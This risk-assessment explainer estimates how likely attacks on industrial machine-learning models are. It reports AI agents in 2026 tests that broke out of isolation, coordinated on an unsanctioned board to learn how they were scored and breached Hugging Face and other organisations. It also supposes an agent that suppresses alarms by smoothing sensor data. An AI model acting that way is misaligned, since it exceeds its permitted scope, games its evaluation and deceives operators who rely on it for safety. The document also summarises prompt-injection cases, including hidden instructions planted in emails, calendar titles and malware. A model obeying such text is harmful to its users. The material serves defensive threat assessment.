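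An insider who attacked a model would have a better excuse than one who sabotaged equipment directly. An engineer who opens the wrong valve may have to explain it the same day. If the engineer instead labels an hour of faulty operation as normal in the training data, it looks like a clerical mistake, and the damage may not appear until after the model is next retrained. This kind of attack suits an insider who wants to keep their job, but not one who wants their employer to know who took revenge.

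Competitors usually want information that saves them years of development. Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine manufacturer, recruited an engineer at a subsidiary of its American supplier AMSC to steal the software that controlled the turbines. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. The theft required no attack on a model, because the engineer could copy the source code.

A competitor with a customer's login could use model extraction to get a similar result without an accomplice. The supplier might notice only heavy use, and would find the theft harder to prove than if somebody had taken a file. Damaging a rival's model is less attractive, because the competitor would risk prosecution for an uncertain commercial gain.

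### The test of cheaper alternatives

For each attack on a model, an assessor can ask whether the same attacker, with the access the attack requires, could get the same result more easily. The alternatives include stealing credentials, encrypting computers and changing a setpoint, the value at which a controller tries to hold a pressure or temperature. In terms of the earlier model of an attacker's choice, the attacker prefers the model attack only if

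q_m × B_m − C_m > q_j × B_j − C_j

for every alternative j. As before, q is the estimated chance of success, B the gain and C the cost; m stands for the attack on the model. The left side must also be above zero.

Suppose an intruder on the control network values a broken or stopped compressor at 10. Stopping its controller would work 60% of the time and take effort worth 2, for a net value of 4. Overloading the compressor while evading the detector would work 40% of the time and take effort worth 3, for a net value of 1. The intruder would stop the controller. But if the intruder gains only from damage that nobody notices for months, stopping the controller is worth −2 and evasion is still worth 1, so the intruder would choose evasion. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a change of goal can reverse the choice with no change in skill.

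Hiding sabotage from an anomaly detector requires access to the control network or the sensors. An attacker with that access can often stop the controllers instead, as the attackers in Poland did. Kapoor (2023), in *ICS Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, describes another simple option, which is to change a safety system's trip point or bypass the system, then wait for an ordinary process upset to cause the accident. The attacker could also switch off the detector's computer. Sabotage may go unrecognized even without an effort to hide it, since staff at the smaller Polish plant first suspected their contractors. Evading the detector is the better choice when the attacker wants slow damage that continues for weeks, and when somebody would notice that the detector had stopped working.

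Degrading maintenance predictions requires access to the supplier's training data or the plant's data feed. An intruder with full control of the supplier's cloud has easier options, such as encrypting it or changing the predictions after the model has made them. The intruder might also find passwords there that give direct access to customers' plants. Poisoning the data is the better choice for an attacker who can write to the data but not to the finished predictions, or who expects to lose access soon, because the effect can outlast the intrusion. It could also reach every customer whose model learns from the same data. Its great weakness is that the attacker cannot choose the week in which a neglected bearing fails, so it would have been useless to someone who wanted to hit Poland on a particular cold day.

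An attacker who wants to steal a process model would first look for the file. If it is out of reach, emails and drawings may contain much of the same knowledge. The attackers in Poland used stolen passwords to download messages and files about control systems and network modernisation from cloud services such as Exchange and SharePoint. Extraction is the better option for people who have permission to query the model but cannot reach the server, including many customers and contractors, because it is less risky for them than a break-in. It is also the only one of these four attacks that needs no intrusion, so normal security monitoring may miss it.

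An attacker can manipulate the language-model assistant by altering a single document. They could instead deceive the technician directly with a forged bulletin that says to skip the seal inspection, but anybody who knows the equipment might question it. Hidden text leaves the visible page looking genuine. A hidden instruction is therefore the better choice when the attacker can get a document into the library, expects people to read it, and needs only a small change in what they do. An attacker who wants access to the plant's network would still find it simpler to send a phishing email asking for a password. This could change if the owner connects the assistant to other systems, for example by letting it send email or create work orders, because a hidden instruction could then make the assistant act on those systems.

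In all these cases, attackers choose to target the model because they can reach only its data and queries, or because they need the victim to keep trusting the system. Insiders at suppliers and customers with a login often have only this limited access, while a state planning slow sabotage needs the victim's continued trust. Neither reason applies to a ransomware gang, which needs broad access and wants the victim to notice. An assessor should therefore not assume that the most frequent attackers on a plant are the most likely to attack its models.

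### How intent differs between sectors

The same attacker will value a gas field and a biscuit factory differently. Kapoor includes this as "target attractiveness" when estimating likelihood. The table below breaks attractiveness into four parts. The ratings are broad judgements, and a particular company may differ from its sector.

| Sector | Strategic value | Ability to pay a ransom | Public visibility of an attack | Dependence on AI |
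|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | High for exporters and their customers | High | Moderate, unless supplies fail | Growing, mostly advisory |
| Electricity | High | Mixed | High | Growing, uneven between sites |
| Water | High locally | Often low | High | Low at small utilities |
| Nuclear | High | High | Very high, even without damage | Low in safety functions |
| Manufacturing | Varies with the product | Mixed | Usually low | High in some factories |

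A strategically important industry can account for a small share of cyber incidents. Norway's gas became much more important to Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet Computer Weekly reports that only 1% of Norwegian cyber incidents in 2024 occurred in the petroleum sector. Norwegian companies have meanwhile promoted AI as a way to raise efficiency and moved large amounts of operational data to cloud services, which gives more outsiders some access to the data that models depend on. But a state that wants to stop the gas has other options. Lars Gjesvik, a researcher who had studied the sector's security, told The Record's *Norway PM* in 2022 that there were easier ways to disrupt gas flows than a major cyber attack.

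The spread of wind and solar power has created many small targets in the electricity industry. Dragos points out that these sites operate on tight budgets, depend on remote connections and are often too small for security rules to apply. Many also share the same configuration, so an attacker can reuse a method that works at one site. If the sites also share a supplier's detector, the work of studying it would apply to many targets, which could make evasion worthwhile even for an attacker who wouldn't attempt it against a single farm.

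Water utilities often have little money for a ransom but attract attackers who want to frighten people. Poland's domestic intelligence service warned in May 2026 that intrusions at water-treatment plants posed a direct risk to supplies, according to The Record. Attackers may be intent on harming a small utility with weak passwords and no machine learning, but the likelihood of an attack on a model there is close to zero.

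Some attackers in the nuclear sector may want to cause fear. Chatham House describes a 2014 attack on South Korea's nuclear operator in which hackers, allegedly from North Korea, stole reactor blueprints and employees' details, partly to undermine public trust. The government said they had not reached any control systems. A group with similar aims could gain from claiming to have deceived a reactor's AI, even if it had not. Chatham House sees only a small chance of a cyber attack causing a meltdown, because reactors have back-up safety features. It expects some small modular reactors to run remotely with no staff on site. Attackers would gain more from misleading the software at such a reactor, because no one would be there to notice.

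Attackers have the widest range of motives in manufacturing. The Polish manufacturer attacked in December 2025 had no link to the energy companies. CERT Polska considers it a target of opportunity, because somebody had stolen its firewall configuration and published it, including on a forum used by criminals. Ransomware gangs like factories because expensive downtime pushes owners to pay, although the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro refused to after an attack in 2019. A chip or battery manufacturer has more to fear from competitors if its process model draws on years of experiments, since that model may be worth more than any of its machines.

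### How assessors infer intent

Assessors can't observe intent directly, so they infer it from a group's past targets, its statements and what it looks for inside a network, all of which can mislead. Before December 2025, the public record would have supported rating the Static Tundra group high for espionage and low for sabotage, since nobody had publicly attributed destructive activity to it. If CERT Polska is right to attribute that month's sabotage to the group, the low sabotage rating would have been wrong.

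Attackers' statements are sometimes useful evidence of their motives. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not to cause trouble for society, which fitted its behaviour. But political groups tend to exaggerate what they have done, and states often deny their involvement. The method of attack can also reveal a goal. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* cites the choice of a wiper as evidence that the attackers meant to disrupt or destroy. This kind of evidence usually arrives too late for a forecast about the same victim.

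Reconnaissance is more useful because it comes earlier. At the large Polish plant, the intruders mostly opened systems with "scada" in their names, a common term for industrial control software. At the smaller one, they searched for industrial protocols and connected to controllers four days before the attack. This suggested an interest in the control systems. An intruder preparing to attack a model would need different information, such as the detector's alarm threshold, its training data or the supplier's retraining schedule.

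Bayes' rule shows how much such a sign of intent should change an estimate. Suppose 1% of intruders at a plant intend to attack a model, and they are ten times as likely as other intruders to copy the detector's settings. If an intruder copies the settings, the odds that they intend to attack a model rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The sign is important, but the intruder probably has no such intent and is copying everything on the server.

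Intent can change much faster than skill or access. According to ESET, Sandworm mostly spied on Polish companies until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then launched destructive attacks on Polish logistics companies in October 2022. A state that has already prepared its access only has to decide to use it. An estimate based on calm years will therefore be too low for a crisis, and one made during a crisis may be too high for the following year.

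One solution is to estimate the two conditions separately. Suppose the chance of an acute crisis this year is 10%, and that a state would attack a particular plant's model with a probability of 5% in a crisis and 0.2% otherwise. The combined probability is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0068

or about 0.7%. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the crisis, which might never occur. If a crisis begins, the owner can move straight to the 5% figure without repeating the whole assessment.

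### AI agents without a human attacker

All these methods assume that a person has decided to attack, but several incidents in 2026 did not fit that assumption. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored.

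The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Hugging Face is not an industrial company, and nothing reported about the other breaches shows that an agent reached operational technology. These incidents show that an unintended attack on an outside organisation is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often one would happen to an industrial plant.

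NIST's scales for capability, intent and targeting don't fit such an event well. The agents had the capability, but nobody had chosen the victim. Scoring the agents' intent as zero would wrongly imply that the attack was impossible, and scoring the testers' intent instead would describe people who wanted a safe test. The threat of arrest may also do little to deter an agent unless its training makes it avoid illegal acts. Technical obstacles still matter, although a capable agent may look for a way round them, as a human attacker would.

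The start of such an incident is closer to an equipment failure than to a decision to attack, and an assessor can treat it as a rate:

expected incidents per year = n × e × r

Here n is the number of agent runs a year with the skill and network access to cause harm, e is the proportion of those runs that go beyond their permitted targets, and r is the proportion of those that reach the system in question. If there were a million such runs a year, one in 10,000 went beyond its permitted targets, and one in 10,000 of those reached a plant's model, the expected number would be 0.01 a year across all plants. Nobody has measured these values for industry. The Hugging Face attack also shows that runs are not independent. Hundreds of agents took part in that one incident, so counting each as a separate attack would inflate the rate.

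The test of easier alternatives also changes, because the agent's goal may come from the task it was given. Suppose the owner of the example gas plant gives an agent access to the detector's data and asks it to reduce false alarms. The agent might discover that smoothing the pressure readings prevents alarms, even when a compressor is failing. Nobody would have intended an attack, but the agent would have exploited the detector much as an evasion attack does. The agent would also have an insider's access from the start, so the owner has to consider what its own agents can change as well as which outsiders might want to do harm.

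## What attacks have been recorded, and what does an empty record show?

A record of past attacks would be the most direct evidence of how often attackers target industrial models. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes the main public catalogue of attacks on AI, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). The July 2026 release, *ATLAS* (2026), contains 68 case studies, none of which involves an attack on a plant, power grid or pipeline. Accounts of the industrial intrusions described earlier, from Stuxnet to the Polish attacks, also mention no attack on a machine-learning model.

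A catalogue can be empty because attacks are rare or because nobody notices and reports them. These explanations lead to very different estimates, so an empty catalogue doesn't show that the likelihood is zero.

### How MITRE grades the evidence

ATLAS divides attacks into techniques, such as poisoning training data or building a copy of the target model. In September 2025, MITRE began to give each technique one of three levels of maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define by the evidence that the technique works:

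| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in an authorised mock attack or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI |
| Realized | A hostile actor has used it in a real incident |

The levels measure published evidence, not difficulty. MITRE rates searching a company's technical blogs for details of its AI as only "feasible", although this is easy. It rates collecting publicly available models and data, which takes more work, as "realized". A step can therefore have a low level because nobody has documented it, even if it is easy.

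MITRE also gives each technique one level across all settings. A single real attack on a phishing detector makes evasion "realized", even if nobody has evaded a detector on a compressor. The attack doesn't have to succeed for the technique to count as realized. For an industrial estimate, it helps to apply MITRE's definitions to each setting separately. The grades below are judgements, since MITRE does not grade techniques by sector.

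| Attack | Evidence from industrial systems | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Feasible on recorded data; arguably demonstrated on small physical testbeds | Realized against phishing detectors and identity checks |
| Poisoning | Feasible on recorded testbed data | Realized against a chatbot |
| Extraction | No case in ATLAS | Realized against a commercial language model |
| Indirect prompt injection | No case in ATLAS | Demonstrated many times; realized at least once, without success |

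### The 68 case studies

MITRE labels 50 of the case studies as exercises and 18 as incidents. These labels don't quite match the maturity levels. For example, MITRE labels one case as an incident in which researchers discovered that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. They found passwords and the keys to stored videos there. An attacker with the same access could have corrupted the model, but MITRE describes no such attack.

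The table below sorts the case studies by attack class. Some entries could go in more than one row. For example, in two exercises researchers copied a model to evade the original, and the table lists both under evasion.

| Attack class | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 10 | 4 |
| Poisoning and model tampering | 4 | 2 |
| Extraction | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt injection and bypassing a model's safeguards | 25 | 2 |
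| Other | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 18 |

Most of the "other" cases are attacks near AI or attacks with AI, as defined earlier. They include theft of computing power, malware hidden in model files, and malware that gets its next command from a language model. Counting all 18 incidents as attacks on models would give twice the true number.

Even the nine remaining incidents can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many models were in use or for how long. The catalogue's growth doesn't measure attackers' activity either. It grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 68 ten months later, but only eight of the 35 additions are incidents, and seven of those eight happened in September 2025 or earlier. In the same period, MITRE made it easier for outsiders to submit cases and moved to monthly releases.

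The catalogue's contents also depend on who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for helping with the project. Five are banks and several sell security products. Siemens is the only major maker of industrial control equipment on the list, and no grid or pipeline operator is listed.

MITRE records ordinary intrusions in a separate catalogue, ATT&CK, which has a section on industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release added campaigns against American water utilities. These would count as adversarial machine learning only if the attackers exploited a model.

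### What real attackers did

Three of the nine incidents that exploited a model involved identity checks. In China, two people bought personal details and face photographs on a black market and used software to turn the photographs into video. They fed the video through a virtual camera to a tax office's facial-recognition service, then sent invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million. In California, a man photographed himself in wigs for forged driving licences and wore the same wigs in the selfies he submitted to the identity service ID.me. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. This is a weak example of evasion, because a clerk comparing the selfie with the licence photograph might have made the same mistake as the model. The third case is ProKYC, a tool criminals can buy to produce fake documents and selfie videos.

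Three more incidents involved security software. In the phishing case mentioned earlier, the altered logos fooled the model that checked for imitated brands, but other parts of the detection system still flagged the pages, according to MITRE. In the second incident, somebody uploaded many variants of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files. Several companies then began to classify the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. It is unclear whether the uploader meant to poison the companies' training data. The third involved a malware prototype containing instructions for any language model examining it to report that it had found no malware. Check Point, the security company that discovered the prototype, found that the instructions did not work on the models it tested.

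The remaining three were attacks on AI services. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials and its own software to get past the safeguards on a commercial image-generating service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting the abilities of its model Claude through about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries.

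The attackers in these incidents used wigs, edited logos, purchased software or very large numbers of queries. None of MITRE's summaries describes an attacker calculating the smallest change that would fool a model, as laboratory attacks often do. The attackers also reached the models through channels intended for customers or the public, although Storm-2139 needed stolen credentials. The example plant's compressor detector has no such channel, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often it would be attacked. They do suggest that an attacker who got access would try something crude first.

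### Exercises that resemble an industrial attack

Of the plant's systems, the language-model assistant has the closest parallels in ATLAS. Half of the 50 exercises use prompt injection, often through documents that an office assistant reads, such as emails, shared files and support tickets. In 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email containing false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions told Copilot to rely on that email alone and cite it as its source. If the user asked for the details of a wire transfer, Copilot would give the attacker's account number with a convincing reference. The same approach could give a technician the wrong service interval, with a reference to what looks like a genuine bulletin.

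In another exercise, researchers from SafeBreach put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the title, and an ordinary reply from the victim, such as "thanks", then triggered the instructions. The researchers used this to control connected windows, lights and boilers in a home. The example plant's assistant has no connection to equipment, so this attack would fail there.

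Exercises against detectors show how attackers might learn about a model they cannot see. Researchers at Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging in the antivirus product Cylance and found the model's scores in the logs. They also used the logs to find a second model that could override the first. They got malware past the product by adding text from trusted files to exploit this second model. An industrial detector might have a similar weakness if it keeps detailed diagnostic logs or has a list of exceptions that override its alarms.

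In other exercises, the researchers had resources that someone attacking a plant would lack. A team at Palo Alto Networks used about 60 million packet headers to build a substitute for a detector of malicious web traffic. The substitute caught about 99% of malicious traffic, and the team then designed packets that the original detector classed as harmless. An attacker could not easily collect that many examples of one compressor's behaviour, let alone of its faults.

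Weaknesses at suppliers may matter more than weaknesses at the plant. Trend Micro, a security company, found over 8,000 private stores of software packages exposed on the internet. The stores held over 1,000 different AI models, and about 70% of the stores let strangers alter their contents. Researchers at the French company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app, including encrypted ones, which they captured after the app had decrypted them. A supplier that ships the same detector to many customers faces this problem too, since anyone who owns a copy can study it. These findings support a higher estimate of how likely attackers are to gain access to suppliers' models, but they do not show that attackers have used such access against a plant.

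### What researchers and practitioners report

Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers generally prefer simple tactics. Many laboratory attacks depend on gradients, which are calculations of how each part of an input affects the model's output. They base their argument on three case studies of real systems, including the phishing detector, and a review of papers from leading security conferences.

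The case studies are valuable because they concern attacks on working products, but they may favour simple attacks. In the phishing study, researchers looked at pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so the sample would not have included a skilful attack that made the detector confident in a wrong answer. A cropped logo is also easier to recognise as deliberate than a slight change to thousands of pixels. The study is therefore good evidence that simple attacks occur, but weaker evidence that advanced ones do not.

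Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris reviewed the research literature and reports of real attacks in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). They found limited evidence of attacks outside research and concluded that most organisations do not need models specially trained to resist them. Many threats are unlikely or are better handled by an ordinary measure, such as restricting access. They recommend such models in some cases. Their review concerns the average organisation, whereas an operator of gas compressors faces different attackers, who could cause different harm.

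Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 machine-learning practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), and some reported attacks. "Industry" in the title means business in general. For a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how their organisations use AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six attacks that researchers study most. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have.

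Unlike ATLAS, a survey has a known number of respondents, so it can measure what share of practitioners know of an attack. That share isn't a rate of attacks per model per year. Two colleagues may report the same event, people interested in security may be more willing to answer, and nobody can report an attack they did not notice.

For *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse and colleagues also combined published cases with unpublished ones they had collected themselves. Their database contained only 32 security incidents, many of which involved failures of ordinary security practice. The unpublished cases show that public records are incomplete.

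### Why there may be no industrial cases

There may have been few attacks because there has been little to attack. Many plants have no machine-learning model, or have had one for only a year or two. Plants that do have one usually also have easier targets, such as a controller with a default password. If these were the only reasons for the empty record, it would mean that few attacks have happened so far.

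A less reassuring explanation is that staff may mistake attacks for faults. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant did so at first, even though the attackers had openly locked the controllers. A poisoned maintenance model is much harder to notice. When its predictions get worse and a bearing fails, engineers may reasonably conclude that the model was never very good. The frauds against identity checks eventually came to light because money had gone to the wrong people, but a worn bearing is not evidence that anyone attacked the model.

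Even an engineer who suspects an attack may be unable to prove it. To show that somebody falsified a detector's inputs, an investigator needs the readings the detector received, an independent record of what the sensors measured, and the version of the model that was running. The plant's data historian may keep only averages, and the supplier may overwrite the previous model and its training data at each retraining. Without this evidence, the incident ends up in the maintenance records instead of the security records.

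An owner who does establish the facts may have no duty to publish them. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in essential sectors to report significant incidents to the authorities, meaning those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others. An evasion attempt that staff stopped early might not qualify, and even if it did, a confidential report wouldn't create a public record. Owners also have reasons to keep quiet, including legal claims, worried customers and the risk of showing other attackers what worked. The fourth target of the Polish attack took eight months to become public.

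Failed attacks are particularly likely to go unrecorded. In July 2025, somebody modified an Amazon programming tool so that it would instruct an AI agent to delete the user's files. The added code reached an official release but did not run because of a syntax error. The incident is in ATLAS partly because the change was visible in a public code repository. A similar failed attack inside a private control network could leave no trace that anybody would recognise.

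The record in ATLAS depends heavily on who is watching for attacks. Security companies, or the technology companies and software projects involved, reported most of the 18 incidents. A government response team in Ukraine reported one, and no operator of industrial equipment reported any. Incidents can also take years to appear. The altered phishing pages date from December 2022 but entered ATLAS only in September 2025.

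Attacks on industrial models may be harder to detect than other attacks for another reason. As the comparison with easier alternatives showed, an intruder on a control network gains most from attacking the model when the damage has to stay hidden. The intruders with the most reason to attack a detector will therefore try hardest to keep the attack from being recorded. An assessor should not assume that owners recognise these attacks as often as they recognise ransomware, which displays a ransom demand.

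### Five hundred plant-years without an attack

Statistics can show how much an empty record rules out. Suppose 50 gas plants have each run an anomaly detector for ten years, giving 500 plant-years with no recorded attack on any detector. Assume for now that every attack would have been recorded, that attacks occur independently, and that the attack rate is the same at every plant and in every year.

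If λ is the rate of attacks per plant-year and T the number of plant-years, the expected number of attacks is λT. The probability of seeing none is

P(no attacks) = e^(−λT)

At a rate of 0.1% per plant a year, the expected number of attacks over 500 plant-years is 0.5, and the probability of seeing none is about 61%. At 1% a year, the expected number is 5, and the probability of seeing none is 0.7%. The empty record is therefore consistent with the lower rate but hard to reconcile with the higher one.

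The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

e^(−500λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 500 ≈ 3/500 = 0.006

or 0.6% a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For any number of plant-years without an event, dividing 3 by that number gives the bound.

This figure means that if the true rate were above 0.6%, a record this long would be empty less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as meaning that the rate is probably about 0.6%, or that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower. The record also cannot distinguish between very low rates. It would be empty 61% of the time at a rate of 0.1% and 95% of the time at 0.01%, so both rates remain plausible although one is ten times the other.

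As in the earlier example of 40 plants, a shared supplier would violate the assumption of independence. For an attack through that supplier, the record amounts to ten years of observing one supplier, so the bound is 3/10, or 30% a year.

### When most attacks go unrecorded

The calculation so far assumes perfect detection. Suppose instead that staff notice 80% of attacks, recognise half of those as attacks instead of faults, and report half of those they recognise. The share of attacks that enters the record is then

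0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

or one in five. If d is this share, the expected number of recorded attacks is λdT instead of λT. The 500 plant-years are worth only as much as 100 plant-years with perfect detection, and the upper bound rises to 3/100, or 3% a year.

The share is uncertain. An owner could estimate part of it by running drills, in which a test team feeds falsified readings to a copy of the detector and staff investigate the results without knowing which readings are false. If staff recognised two attacks out of ten, the best estimate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%. For the same empty record, the low end gives an upper bound of roughly 24% a year and the high end roughly 1%. Staff may also be more alert during a drill than on an ordinary night shift, and a drill does not test whether the company would publish what they found.

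The table compares two possible attack rates over the same 500 plant-years to show how quickly the evidence weakens. The last column shows how many times more probable an empty record is at the lower rate than at the higher one.

| Share of attacks recorded | Chance of an empty record at 0.1% a year | Chance of an empty record at 1% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 0.7% | 90 |
| 20% | 90% | 37% | 2.5 |
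| 1% | 99.5% | 95% | 1.05 |

If every attack is recorded, the empty record is strong evidence for the lower rate. If one attack in five is recorded, it is weak evidence, and an assessor who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 71%. If only one in a hundred is recorded, the assessor learns almost nothing from the empty record.

### From an upper bound to an estimate

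An upper bound can rule out high rates, but an assessor comparing risks needs a central estimate. Dividing the number of recorded attacks by the number of plant-years gives zero, which would imply that an attack can never happen. Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the rate before seeing the record, and then using the record to update it.

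A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. He designed it so that the conclusions do not depend on how the analyst expresses the quantity, for example as a rate per year or as the average time between attacks. For a rate of this kind, the prior is proportional to 1/√λ. Its effect on the mean is the same as adding half an attack to the record:

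mean rate = (recorded attacks + 0.5) / T = 0.5/500 = 0.001

or 0.1% a year with full detection. The updated distribution is lopsided, with most of its probability at very low rates and a long tail of higher ones. Its median is only about 0.05%, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 0.4%. Unlike the earlier bound, this last figure is a direct statement of belief about the rate, but it depends on the prior. If one attack in five gets recorded, T falls to 100 and the mean rises to 0.5%.

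From the same distribution, the probability of at least one attack next year across all 50 plants is about 5% if every attack is recorded and 18% if only one in five is. An owners' association or an insurer would need to know about that difference, even though the record is empty in both cases.

The half attack comes from the prior, not from any observation, so when the record is empty the prior determines much of the estimate. A flat prior, which initially treats all rates as equally plausible, adds the equivalent of a whole attack and doubles the mean to 0.2%. An assessor should state which prior an estimate uses and check whether another reasonable prior would change the decision.

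A better prior uses what the assessor already knows about access, skill and intent. Suppose this evidence suggests a rate of about 1% a year, but the assessor has so little confidence in it that it counts as only half an attack in 50 plant-years. Adding 500 plant-years with no recorded attacks lowers the mean to 0.5/550, or about 0.09%, if every attack gets recorded. If only one attack in five gets recorded, the mean falls to 0.5/150, or 0.33%. If one in a hundred gets recorded, it falls only to about 0.9%.

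### Why past years may mislead

All these calculations treat past and future plant-years as equivalent. Only years in which a plant was running a model belong in the count. If the 50 plants had adopted their detectors gradually and run them for only 100 of the 500 plant-years, the upper bound would be 3% even if every attack were recorded. If only one attack in five were recorded, it would be 15%.

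AI agents can now do some of the work that used to require an expert, which further weakens the older evidence. The absence of attacks when few people could carry them out is a less reliable guide to years when more people can.

An assessor can reflect this by giving older years less weight. If the latest year counts in full and each earlier year counts 70% as much as the one after it, ten years at 50 plants count as about 162 plant-years instead of 500. Assuming full detection, the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 1.9%. The 70% figure is a judgement. A sudden change, such as the start of an international crisis, could make even last year a poor guide.

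Wider deployment also raises the expected number of attacks. At a constant rate of 0.1% per plant per year, 50 plants would average one attack every 20 years, and 2,000 plants would average two a year. The rate may also rise, since attackers have more reason to study a detector that many plants use.

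## How have industrial sectors been assessed so far?

Published assessments of AI and industrial security rate different events, so a rating of "highly unlikely" in one can be consistent with a "high" likelihood in another. KraftCERT, a non-profit that helps energy companies in Norway and Iceland deal with cyber attacks, published its yearly threat assessment in Norwegian in April 2026, and Havtil has summarised it in English. Spirito and Lamb (2023) attacked the control system of a simulated nuclear reactor for *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, a study by Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology. In a 2024 study for Havtil, Markussen and colleagues considered how AI could contribute to a major offshore accident.

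| | KraftCERT | Spirito and Lamb | Markussen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Attacks that disrupt or destroy operations in the sector | Attacks on a control system's training data, live data or models | Unsafe conditions to which AI contributes |
| Evidence | Past incidents, other threat reports and members' experience | Experiments on a testbed | Research, standards and industry practice |
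| Scale for attacks | Words such as "likely" | Low, medium, high | None |
| Main omission | A rating for attacks on models | Whether anyone gets access or wants to attack | Attacks that only stop production |

### KraftCERT on petroleum and power

According to Havtil's summary, KraftCERT considers it likely that attackers will disrupt operations. In the most likely case, ransomware hits the office network and the company stops production as a precaution because it doesn't know how far the attack has spread. KraftCERT considers successful destructive attacks on OT highly unlikely in the short term. Such attacks require a lot of money and expertise, close knowledge of the plant and its physical process, and advanced malware that the attacker has to use precisely.

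An earlier edition, KraftCERT's *Trusselvurdering 2024* (2024), defines a destructive attack as one meant to wreck equipment, damage the surroundings or kill people. It ranks attackers' goals from easiest to hardest: gaining access, stealing data, disrupting deliveries, destroying something, and taking control of the process. Destruction is hard partly because the attacker often has to disable safety functions while attacking the control system. KraftCERT's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, in which it counts one cyber attack with a destructive effect in more than ten years of conflict. That attack permanently disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network. KraftCERT classes the attacks that cut power to Ukrainian cities in 2015 and 2016 as disruption.

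Other bodies define destructive attacks differently. *Trusselvurdering 2024* (Nodeland, 2024), a presentation of the same assessment, noted that the Danish authorities had raised their threat level for destructive attacks that year, but that they counted wipers and massive denial-of-service attacks as destructive. The wiper in the Polish attacks of December 2025 would meet the Danish definition. Under KraftCERT's definition, the stronger candidate is the corrupted firmware at the wind and solar farms, which disabled controllers much as the Viasat attack disabled modems. Anyone who reuses a rating for "destructive attacks" therefore needs to use its definition as well.

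Nodeland also defined "likely" as 60–90%, "highly likely" as more than 90% and "highly unlikely" as less than 10%. If the 2026 assessment uses the same scale, the chance of a successful destructive attack is below 10%, but the risk to each site depends on whether that figure applies to a group of sites or a single company. If it is the chance of at least one success among 200 equally exposed sites, and attacks on them are independent, the limit for each site is about 0.05%. If it is the chance for any single company, the limit is 10%, about 200 times as high. The period is also vague, although the 2024 edition describes one to three years as the "short and medium term".

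KraftCERT's statements from different years can seem to conflict for the same reason. In 2025 it called attacks on Norwegian oil and gas unlikely, as Computer Weekly reported. In a 2024 document, it had called disruptive attacks on companies in its sectors likely but major direct incidents in power and petroleum unlikely. A ransomware attack that stops deliveries for a day could be disruptive without being a major incident. Few incidents of any kind affect the petroleum sector, which accounted for only one of the 21 that DNV Cyber tracked in Norway in 2025.

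Havtil's summary reports that KraftCERT considers it highly likely that attacks will increase, especially from less sophisticated attackers, because AI makes it easier to gather information and get started. This is compatible with the low rating for destruction, since most of the additional attackers would still lack knowledge of the process. In 2024 KraftCERT expected AI to help attackers combine network addresses and plant layouts into an attack plan, but only if people who understood the control system directed it. AI agents have since completed an attack on a simulated industrial system, so the assumption that attackers need this expertise needs checking more often than the rest of the reasoning.

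### What KraftCERT's rating implies for models

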